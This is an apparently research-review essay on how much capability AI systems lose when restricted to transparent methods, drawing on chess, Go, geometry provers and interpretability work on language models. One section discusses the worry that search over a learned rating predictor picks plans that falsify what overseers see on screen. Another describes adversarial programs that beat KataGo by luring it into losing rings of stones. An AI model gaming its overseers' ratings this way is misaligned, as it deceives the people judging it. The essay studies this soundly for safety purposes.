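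The largest Transformer has 270 million parameters and learned chess entirely from Stockfish's evaluations. The researchers had Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion pairs of a position and a move, which would take one processor about 24 years. The network therefore plays without search but depends on search done in advance. It was rated 412 Elo points below Stockfish at the setting used to train it, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against that opponent. It also sometimes failed to win a won game, because it rated several winning moves as equally good and switched between plans. In its online games, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

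The Transformer was rated 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, a rating that Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs there was about 600 points lower, at 2,299. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the evidence doesn't justify the word "grandmaster", since online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

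Searchless play has improved since then. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a network better suited to the geometry of a chessboard. It was rated 2,374 when it played its most probable move and 2,466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move. The researchers set their rating scale by assigning the older Transformer the same 2,299, so the new network without a deep search was about level with AlphaZero using 400 simulations, although the two never played each other. Choosing its most probable move took the new network about 1/56 of the computation the older Transformer needed.

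This network also learned from search. Its training games came from an earlier version of Leela that examined 600 positions per move, and early experiments suggested that the strength of that version mattered far more than the kind of network it used. The better network did not make search unnecessary. When Monroe and colleagues put it into the full Leela program, it added over 100 points compared with an older network of similar size. Versions of Leela with such networks then won three online tournaments ahead of Stockfish, one of them a knockout.

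Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a released version of the same network by having it play itself without search, so that it would learn what works for a player who can't look ahead. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Training on puzzles alone produced larger gains on puzzles but lowered its playing strength by about 260 Elo points. That result is a good reason to distrust puzzle scores as a measure of how much search is worth. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, the Transformer and AlphaZero with search solved almost the same share of puzzles, 95.4% and 95.6%, but AlphaZero was 171 Elo points stronger.

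Learning can therefore do much of what search does during a game. But the best networks here that play without search are still rated several hundred points below programs that search, and a developer restricted to systems with little opaque learning couldn't use these networks.

### Replacing the network with written rules

A developer under the restriction would keep the search and use the best evaluation that people can write. The effect of the restriction therefore depends on how much weaker this program would be than one with a learned network, and chess provides the best measurements of that difference.

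AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish 8 was an early version of this comparison. Stockfish 8 still judged positions with hand-written rules, and it searched with alpha-beta pruning, a form of minimax that skips moves once it is clear they can't affect the choice. Over 100 games with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points.

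Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second in this match, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero. AlphaZero's learned network made up for the difference by directing its search towards far fewer, more promising moves. But the number of positions is a poor measure of compute, because AlphaZero does much more arithmetic on each one. The programs also ran on different hardware, with four TPUs for AlphaZero and 64 processor threads and one gigabyte of memory for storing positions for Stockfish, so the match doesn't give a compute multiple. They also searched in different ways, so we can't credit all 100 points to the network.

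At the time, there was a good argument for changing the search and the evaluation together. Silver and colleagues wrote that a neural network makes occasional large errors, which minimax can carry up to the final decision, whereas averaging over many positions tends to cancel them out. Alpha-beta programs with neural networks had never been able to compete with those that used faster, handwritten rules, and programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than alpha-beta ones. Replacing AlphaZero's network with handwritten rules would therefore have produced a poor program. The sensible design with little opaque learning was Stockfish, which combined handwritten rules with alpha-beta search.

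By contrast, Stockfish's developers kept its alpha-beta search when they changed its evaluation in 2020. The new evaluation used a neural network small enough to run on ordinary processors, and the program had to update only part of it after a typical move. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined more than 50 million positions per second, about half as many as before.

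The network's 93-point lead in the first test came from games with one processor thread and 10 seconds per player, plus a tenth of a second per move. Stockfish's developers also ran 40,000 games with eight threads and twice the time, which gave both versions up to sixteen times as much processor time. The lead was then 89 points, so extra search evidently did little to make up for the weaker evaluation when both versions got it. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives a larger figure for the first official release with the network, but this compares it with the previous release and so includes other improvements.

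The later gap of about 250 points may be partly because the developers stopped improving the written rules. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, which gives the text of the 2023 change, says they had kept the rules "in frozen form" since Stockfish 12, about three years earlier. Continued work might have narrowed the gap somewhat. But the rules were already the product of many years of testing, and the same text calls them "probably the best of its class", so more work probably would not have closed most of the gap.

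The written rules still had one small job in Stockfish, which was to score lopsided positions quickly. In 2020, using them this way had gained the program about 20 points. By 2023, in three tests of 100,000 games each, removing the rules altogether weakened the program by only about two points. The developers decided that this was too little to justify maintaining the rules, which made up roughly a quarter of the program's code. Stockfish 16.1 introduced a second, smaller network to evaluate easily decided positions.

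Chess programs without a learned evaluation were about 90 points weaker at first and perhaps as much as 250 points weaker three years later. AlphaZero without search was between 478 and 693 points weaker than the full program, even when the full program ran only 400 simulations. In Go, by contrast, programs that relied on knowledge written by people never came close to the best human players. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting the pieces, but nobody found a similar shortcut for Go. How much strength a program loses under the restriction depends heavily on whether people already know how to write a decent substitute for the learned part.

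### Olympiad geometry

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024, is a useful check outside board games. It proves theorems like those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how it divides the work between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies written rules to derive every fact it can from the diagram, but it can't add anything to the diagram, and many proofs need an extra point. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, one can join the top corner to the midpoint of the base, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. The language model proposes such points, and the engine then tries again.

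*ResearchClawBench* (2026) reports that AlphaGeometry's engine alone solved 14 of a standard set of 30 problems, and the full system solved 25. When AlphaGeometry's developers used a set of written rules for adding points instead of the language model, the system solved 18. The language model therefore added 11 solutions compared with the engine alone, and seven compared with this transparent substitute.

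In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found that adding points at random was enough to solve 25 olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry had also produced 25 proofs, but Duan and colleagues found that one of those proofs was wrong. Their own system, HAGeo, solved 28 problems on ordinary processors without a neural network. It gives priority to points that have some property beyond the one that defines them. For instance, it may add the midpoint of two existing points if that midpoint also lies on a circle in the diagram, because such coincidences often help with the proof. The older written rules were much more rigid and added a particular point whenever a particular pattern appeared.

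| System | Opaque part | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| Wu's method, which turns the diagram into equations | None | 15 |
| Engine with the first written rules for adding points | None | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Language model | 25 claimed, 24 correct |
| Faster engine with random points | None | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | Language model | 27 |
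| HAGeo | None | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models | 30 |

DeepMind published AlphaGeometry nearly two years before HAGeo overtook it, so the restriction caused a delay even where it eventually made little difference to performance. AlphaGeometry2 had also solved all 30 problems several months before HAGeo appeared.

The comparison is not controlled, because Duan and colleagues also rebuilt the engine. On the same machine, theirs averaged 1.75 seconds per problem instead of 43, which leaves time for many more attempts. A language model with the faster engine might also have solved more than 25. The 30 problems had been public for years, so people could have designed their rules with those problems in mind. A difference of two or three is also small on such a short test. Duan and colleagues consider most of the problems fairly easy and assembled a harder set of 409.

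*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, 2025) reports a broader test, on all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, in which the new version solved 84% and the original 54%. Much of this gain seems to have come from a transparent part of the system, the formal language in which people state the problems. This language covered 66% of the problems at first and 88% after the developers extended it. If the original system's success rate on problems it could express had stayed the same after the extension, it would have solved about 72% of all the problems. On that assumption, the extended language accounts for 18 of the 30 percentage points gained, and better language models, a faster engine and an improved search account for the other 12.

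*Euclid-Omni* (2026) solved 22 of the 30 problems with a language model that learned to propose points from 100,000 examples, compared with 100 million for AlphaGeometry's model. But Euclid-Omni's model had seven billion parameters and had already learned a great deal of mathematics from other text, so fewer examples didn't mean there was less opaque learning.

Transparent methods suit geometry because the engine can check any proposal exactly. A useless extra point wastes a little time, but it can't lead the engine to prove a false theorem, so many quick guesses can replace a few good ones. In chess, the search usually stops long before the end of the game, so nothing corrects a bad evaluation of the last position it reaches. A restricted system should be more competitive where people can write a fast and reliable test of the answer.

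### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, because the scale has no true zero. Dividing the bare Go network's rating of 3,055 by the full AlphaGo Zero program's 5,185 gives 59%, but this is not the share of the program's strength that comes from learning. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would raise the figure to 66% without changing any expected scores.

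Counting solved problems avoids that difficulty, but the answer then depends on which part is counted first. AlphaGeometry's engine solves 14 problems alone and 25 with the language model, so someone who counts the engine first would credit the model with 11. Someone who counts the model first would credit it with none and the engine with all 25, because the model only proposes points and can't prove anything by itself. Both calculations are correct, since those 11 problems needed both parts.

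In AlphaZero, search also contributes to learning during training. The bare network is strong because it learned to imitate millions of searches, so switching off search during a game doesn't remove what search contributed earlier. A network trained without any search would probably be considerably weaker. The quality of the search, in turn, depends on the network that guides it. When the AlphaGo Zero researchers changed only the network's design and kept the training games and search the same, one change added over 600 Elo points and another added about 600 more.

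For someone deciding whether to accept the restriction, the useful number is the performance gap between the best system that uses opaque learning and the best one people could build without it, after redesigning everything else to work without it. They don't need to settle how much of AlphaZero's strength comes from search and how much from learning.

### Superhuman programs can still lose every game

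Whether losing another 100 or 200 Elo points would matter to a chess program depends on its opponents. Chess programs with written rules were already better than any human player, but a program that beats top humans can still lose badly to another program, as happened in Go. AlphaGo Lee defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. A version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days later beat it 100–0, using four TPUs against AlphaGo Lee's 48. Another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals and then lost 89–11 to the final AlphaGo Zero.

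Draws make such gaps look smaller in chess. In both of Stockfish's tests from August 2020, the version with written rules took about 37% of the points, so the rating gap was about the same. But that version won 26% of the games that had a winner in the faster test, and only 17% in the test with more time and processors. If every draw had been replayed until somebody won, its chances of winning would have been roughly one in four in the faster test and one in six in the other.

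A gap of this size does no harm when the work only has to meet a fixed standard. HAGeo's 28 proofs are still valid even though AlphaGeometry2 can prove two more theorems. The same gap could be decisive in trading or computer security, where success depends on outperforming an opponent who is also using AI.

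## Whether explicit search makes the whole system understandable

A limit on opaque learning could exempt hybrids like AlphaZero on the grounds that people can read how they search. Developers would then keep the learned evaluation, which provides much of the strength, and the restriction would reduce their competitiveness only slightly. But the search relies on the network's scores, so being able to read the search may not make the system much safer.

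### Search guided by a wrong value function

Christiano raised this problem about his benchmark system, which searches for actions that people would rate highly. The learned function that predicts those ratings may be accurate on familiar cases and still give a very high score to a bad outcome that never came up in training. The policy and value function can also fail. Many different networks would do equally well on the training cases, and Christiano expects a large number of them to encode goals that only correlated with good ratings there.

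A search is much more likely than random choice to pick an overrated plan, because it picks the plan with the highest score. Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the learned score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 among 10 plans, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million. If the plans' true values instead vary as much as the errors, half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is real. More search then still finds better plans, but it also widens the gap between a plan's score and its worth.

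AlphaZero's averaging reduces errors that vary between positions, but not mistakes the network makes about every position of a certain kind. Christiano worries mainly about systematic mistakes like these. People rate what they see on a screen, and controlling what the screen shows may be easier than improving the world, so a powerful search would tend to find plans that falsify the display. Someone who checked the record of the search would find correct arithmetic and a high predicted rating. Christiano thinks people could fix some of these errors by rating the outcomes that the system overrates. He expects serious trouble only if the learned ratings are very hard to correct.

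### MuZero's learned model of the game

People can read AlphaZero's search partly because the program computes each new position from the rules of the game, so anyone who doubts a line can play it out on a board. MuZero has no rules to compute from. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two programs differ mainly in where the search gets its model of the game, since the search itself is nearly the same.

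Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions that do the job of the rules and of AlphaZero's network:

- representation: s = h(what the program has observed so far)
- dynamics: r, s′ = g(s, a)
- prediction: p, v = f(s)

Here s is a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move a and produces the next hidden state s′ and the reward r for that move. The prediction function turns a hidden state into move probabilities p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does with a real position.

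During training, MuZero follows a sequence of real moves through its model for five steps, and errors in the predicted reward, value and move probabilities are penalised at each step. Training never compares a hidden state with the real position, so the hidden state has, in the MuZero paper's words, "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The model can leave out drifting clouds in a video game if they never affect the score. It can also give the same hidden state to two different positions that call for the same moves and have the same value. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) supports this reading with a proof. Under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a version of MuZero's loss also makes the model's values correct for the way of playing that produced the training games, and a model can get those values right without describing the game faithfully.

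MuZero's dynamics function may also do more than predict the next position. MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go with a smaller network for each position in the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may store earlier calculations, and that each use of the dynamics function may analyse the position further. If so, the function also helps judge who is winning.

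In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained small MuZero models on Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari video games, each with an extra network that reconstructs the board or screen from the model's hidden states. In the board games, the reconstructions were good a few moves ahead but blurred after 20. They were worse for the video games, where small moving objects such as balls or ghosts often blurred or vanished. All five models were also less accurate on the kinds of position that had occurred only early in training.

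Adding the extra network reduced playing strength little, if at all. In 200 games each of Go and Gomoku against versions without it, the models with it were 89 Elo points stronger at Go and 49 stronger at Gomoku. Results on Atari were mixed. This is encouraging for making models more readable, though the networks were tiny by current standards. The extra training also trains the model to keep a picture of the game in its hidden state, so an ordinary MuZero may keep less of one.

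MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model partly because its search can correct some of the model's errors, though Guei and colleagues found that very large search trees could weaken its play. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) gives another reason. The model is inaccurate when evaluating unfamiliar ways of playing, but the move probabilities steer the search towards moves on which it is more accurate. A person who used the search to find out what would happen after an unusual move might therefore get a poor answer, even though MuZero plays very well.

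### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero's search explores real positions, so the unreadable part is the network that evaluates them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked in that network for ideas that chess players already have, such as king safety and mobility. They used the written rules of Stockfish 8 and 116 definitions of their own to calculate the value of each idea for up to 100,000 positions from human games. They then tried to predict those values from the network's internal numbers with a simple weighted sum, called a probe. A penalty kept most weights at zero, so that the probe would detect chess knowledge already in the network rather than learn it itself.

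Probes found many of the ideas in AlphaZero's network. From the tenth of the network's 20 layers, a probe could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The total-score probe's largest disagreements with Stockfish also made sense. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's written rules leave such captures to its search, while AlphaZero's network seems to have already taken them into account.

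But a probe can detect an idea that the network doesn't use, or something that only correlates with the idea being probed for, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Some ideas, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to find. The probes also used positions from ordinary human games, so they give little evidence about what the network does with very strange positions. Researchers can probe only for ideas they have already defined.

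In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't have. They used its search tree as well as its network, and described each candidate idea by a direction in the network's internal numbers. They kept an idea only if it contained something absent from human games and another AI program could learn it from examples. They then turned the ideas into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one puzzle, most players would capture on the edge of the board with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to move its pieces to the other side.

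All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying examples than before. So the best players in the world, at least, can learn some of what is in the network. We can't tell from the study how much of it they could learn, because the researchers had discarded ideas that were hard to teach. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since the players were compared with their own earlier attempts. And someone can learn to predict a move without learning what in the network led to it.

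### Planning inside the network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that some of Leela's planning happens before the search begins, so people can't read all of it in the search tree. They studied Leela's policy network without its search, on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

In one test, they changed a small detail of a position so that the best move was different. They then copied the network's internal numbers for a single square from the altered position into its processing of the original. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important for choosing the first move. Replacing its numbers in a middle layer was typically enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Replacing those of the most influential unrelated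 square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

The researchers also found a connection that carries information from that square back to the square of the first move. Setting the single number that represents this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers, substantially worsened the network's output in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

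These were difficult puzzles chosen to require calculation, so the network may look ahead much less in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a full search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and identified further connections involved in looking ahead. Sandmann and colleagues also cite studies that found planning in networks trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

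This would happen because training rewards these networks for predicting the search's visits, and a network predicts them better if it can work out some of what the search would find. A move may receive hardly any visits because the network has already calculated the opponent's reply, but the search record will contain only the move's low probability. Capping the search's depth doesn't cap this internal planning. Even without search, Leela's network reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess.

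Explicit search can still correct the network's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on puzzles where Leela's network identified the winning move in a middle layer but output a different one. They ran the search used to produce the network's training games, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the winning move. The full program also found the winning moves when it had enough time to search, though the network's incorrect output slowed it down.

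### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

In one case from Go, search often failed to correct the mistake. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network with search much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). These attackers practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use its network to predict its replies.

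The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that prevents KataGo from passing while doing so could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games it played against KataGo with this rule.

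They trained a second attacker against the version with this rule, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It also beat KataGo with the rule switched off:

| KataGo's search (positions per move) | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
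| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. When it searched 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost most of its games against the attacker. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

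KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of these games, often until one move before it lost the ring. The search record would have shown most of the visits going to moves that led to apparently won positions, as the selection formula requires. The error was in the scores, so Wang and colleagues had to examine the network to look for its source. They compared a position containing a ring with one that differed by a single stone and had no ring. The network's internal numbers diverged clearly in a few places at the 26th layer.

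The weakness was hard to remove. KataGo's developer added positions with rings to a small share of the training games, and the original attacker almost stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new program on a Transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's kind of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. They gave the defended programs 65,536 positions per move:

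| Defence | Win rate of an attacker trained to beat it |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three attackers won with rings again, in slightly different shapes that are no harder for a person to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn what it gets wrong. The defenses did make attacks take more computation. Another attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The researchers think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem, although in their nine rounds finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

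These experiments support part of Christiano's argument. A network made a systematic mistake, and the search led the program into positions where the mistake was fatal. But it took a specially trained opponent to exploit the weakness, and apparently nobody had done so in the three years since KataGo's release. The researchers didn't test a program with a hand-written evaluation, which might have had blind spots of its own. Search also has an advantage in Go that it would lack in Christiano's benchmark. The rules of Go determine the result once the ring is captured, so a deep enough search will find the mistake. If the final score is instead a prediction of what people will approve of, searching deeper doesn't bring the system closer to a reliable answer.

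### What explicit search makes easier

The search record is useful even when the scores are opaque. For AlphaZero's surprising queen retreat, it lists three replies by Black and continues each for several moves. A grandmaster can play through these lines and dispute any move in them. Any remaining disagreement is about the final positions, which the network scores without searching further. A policy network that chose the same move without a search would leave no lines to check. But the full record is far too long to read, so people read the few lines that the program visited most, and those are the ones its network already favoured.

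People can also change how the program chooses its moves. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early needed no retraining and made it about 30 Elo points weaker. With the rule, KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither searched, and 461 when both searched 2,048 positions per move. People could remove this failure completely because they understood it well enough to describe it, but they had no similar rule for the rings.

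Changing the program's objective is harder. Leela's network predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately. A draw normally counts as half a win, but a user could change one number in the search to make it count for nothing, and the program would take more risks to avoid draws. Its predictions would still reflect how both sides played in training, when a draw was worth half a point. AlphaZero's network gives only a single value with the original objective built in, so a user would have to retrain it to change the objective.

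Another advantage of explicit search is that it can keep the model of the world separate from the goal. In AlphaZero, the rules are completely separate from the goal because people supply them. The separation is weaker in Christiano's benchmark, where developers could test or replace the model of the world and the predictor of ratings separately, but both are opaque. MuZero largely lacks this separation because developers train its model only to predict rewards, values and moves. A restriction that allowed any system with an explicit search would treat all three designs alike. To let people check predictions separately from goals, the restriction would also have to specify how developers train the model.

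A readable learning algorithm wouldn't remove the problem. Byrnes has mostly worked on a possible design for general AI with a hand-written, readable learning algorithm. He is fairly optimistic that its designers could understand every part of it when they first switch it on. But once it had read a book, it would contain ideas that nobody had put there and become more like the product of a blind search. He says that making it safe would still be very hard, and that one of the problems would be getting it to report what it has learned when nobody can check the answer. He accepts that an opaque learning algorithm would make things even worse.

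## What it costs to make language models less opaque

Nearly everything a language model can do comes from its learned network, and it has no explicit search that people could read. A developer who wants less opacity therefore has to simplify the network, make it work through named concepts, rely on the text the model writes while reasoning, or train an ordinary model and try to understand it afterwards.

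### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary Transformer, each neuron takes in thousands of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one idea may involve many neurons. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network squeezes the work of a much larger, tidier network into too few neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train the tidier network directly by allowing each neuron only a few connections.

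The OpenAI researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in Python programs. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They started with every weight in use and lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

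They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task they looked for the smallest *circuit*, meaning the fewest internal parts and connections that could do the task. To find it, they gave every part a switch and ran a second round of training, which adjusted the switches to turn off as many parts as possible while keeping the error below a set level. A part that is off stays fixed at its average value, so it can't pass on any information about the particular program.

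In one task, the model must close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 parts and nine connections, and a programmer can follow it as easily as a chess player could follow Stockfish's old rules. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the text, an attention component, which moves information between positions, finds the token where the first neuron detected a mark and copies the second neuron's value from it. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

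Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the text so far, so a higher average means deeper nesting. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close only one list when it should close two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary opaque models of similar ability, so studying the transparent model had revealed a weakness they shared.

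Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary, *dense* one that predicted text about equally well. Averaged across tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given level of error. The circuits were also necessary, since performance collapsed when the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network intact.

People don't always understand a small circuit. The researchers worked through only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. They also knew in advance what each circuit was for. Someone might have found the quotation circuit without knowing its task, because its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which matter for the task. The main components of the bracket circuit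 have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily trace it without knowing the task.

### The price of sparse models

With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer of them to be nonzero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better. The wider model has more possible connections, and each neuron has fewer nonzero weights. Larger models therefore offer a better trade-off, but the hardware has to handle an ever larger table of weights, almost all of them zero.

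Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Even the low end exceeds the multiple for Stockfish, whose written rules needed 17 to 50 times as many positions per search as its network. The estimate comes from the method's own developers and covers small models trained on Python code. Nobody knows whether the multiple would be larger or smaller for a model that could hold a conversation.

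Some of this inefficiency could be reduced. Training leaves many neurons that never do anything, and better methods might put them to use. The hardware is a harder problem. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on everything else, so scattered weights must either be processed at the slower rate or be padded with zeros to fill a block, which uses much of the faster rate on multiplying zeros. Special software would help when running the model, but part of each training step would still involve multiplying two solid blocks. Even a chip designed for scattered weights would need extra wiring to carry each number to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered weights are unlikely ever to match the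 capabilities of the best dense models.

The method also works less well as models grow. Keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights "remains a challenge", while leading language models have had hundreds of billions of parameters for years. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger, which is a problem because developers rely heavily on more text to improve their models. The researchers also accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. They hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and use them to study how opaque models work.

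Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the insides of neural networks. They say the gain from extreme sparsity could be substantial, and list unstable training and difficulty of scaling as the main drawbacks.

A restriction that applies only to attention lowers performance much less. An attention component normally draws a little information from every earlier token. Researchers took a language model that was already trained and trained it further to draw on only a few, and its performance stayed close to the original. This makes it easier to trace where information came from, though the rest of the network remains just as opaque. Mild restrictions can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. An earlier design encouraged each neuron to respond to a single concept, but weak traces of other concepts remained,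 and a later step in the network amplified them.

### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a single description of each weight that would hold wherever the model used it. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model describe those places in a short Python function. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied, and calculated how much of its effect came back:

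recovery = 1 − (E_f − E₀) / (E_none − E₀)

E₀ is the untouched model's prediction error, E_none is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and E_f is the error with the weight kept only where the function applies. If removing a weight raises the error from 2.000 to 2.010, and keeping it only where the function applies brings the error back to 2.002, the recovery is 80%. A description passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, if keeping the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and if the description applied to at most half of the text.

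| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the description | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories, same design | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, sampled from one kind of layer. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and differ in sparsity. The sparse one did about six times as well. The gap between the two columns shows that a language model can easily write a plausible description that fails on new text.

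Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Many of those weights hardly affect its predictions, but only about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. A description that passes explains when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. If a developer paid for hundreds of times more computation, the model would still be mostly unexplained, at least by this test.

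### Models that work through named concepts

Some developers allow the network to be complicated, but make its work pass through concepts that people recognise. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, explain the basic design, called a concept bottleneck, with X-rays of knees. One learned function estimates concepts that doctors use, such as the space in the joint and growths on the bone. A second function predicts how severe the disease is from those estimates alone. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

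error in the final answer + λ × error in the concepts

A larger λ puts more weight on predicting the concepts accurately during training. A doctor who sees that the model's estimate of the joint space is wrong can correct it and get a new prediction.

The second function receives only the listed concepts, which is a problem for language. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that this restriction often lowers accuracy, because the bottleneck discards useful information that the concepts don't cover. A fairly short list might be enough to sort film reviews into positive and negative, but a model that can continue any text needs concepts for anything people write about.

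Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) report in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that their models match ordinary ones at classifying text and sometimes beat them. For writing text, which they describe as the harder task, they claim better control and safer output in their summary, but not equal quality. One way to limit any loss of quality is to add a second, opaque path beside the named concepts and train it to carry no information about them. Even if that training works, people still don't know what information the opaque path does carry.

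The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes its bottleneck of more than 100,000 concepts and a goal of reaching millions. Guide Labs reports that the model performs within about 10% of comparable models trained with two to 16 times as much computation.

This result can't be converted into a compute multiple, though it sounds like a small alignment tax. The comparable models used more computation and different training data and methods, any of which could explain the 10%. Isolating the effect of the concepts would require training an ordinary model of the same size on the same text with the same amount of computation. The claim also comes from a company that sells interpretable models. Still, Steerling has far more parameters than the sparse models above, and if an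 independent test confirmed even a rough version of the result, it would be the best evidence that a useful language model can be made less opaque with a moderate alignment tax.

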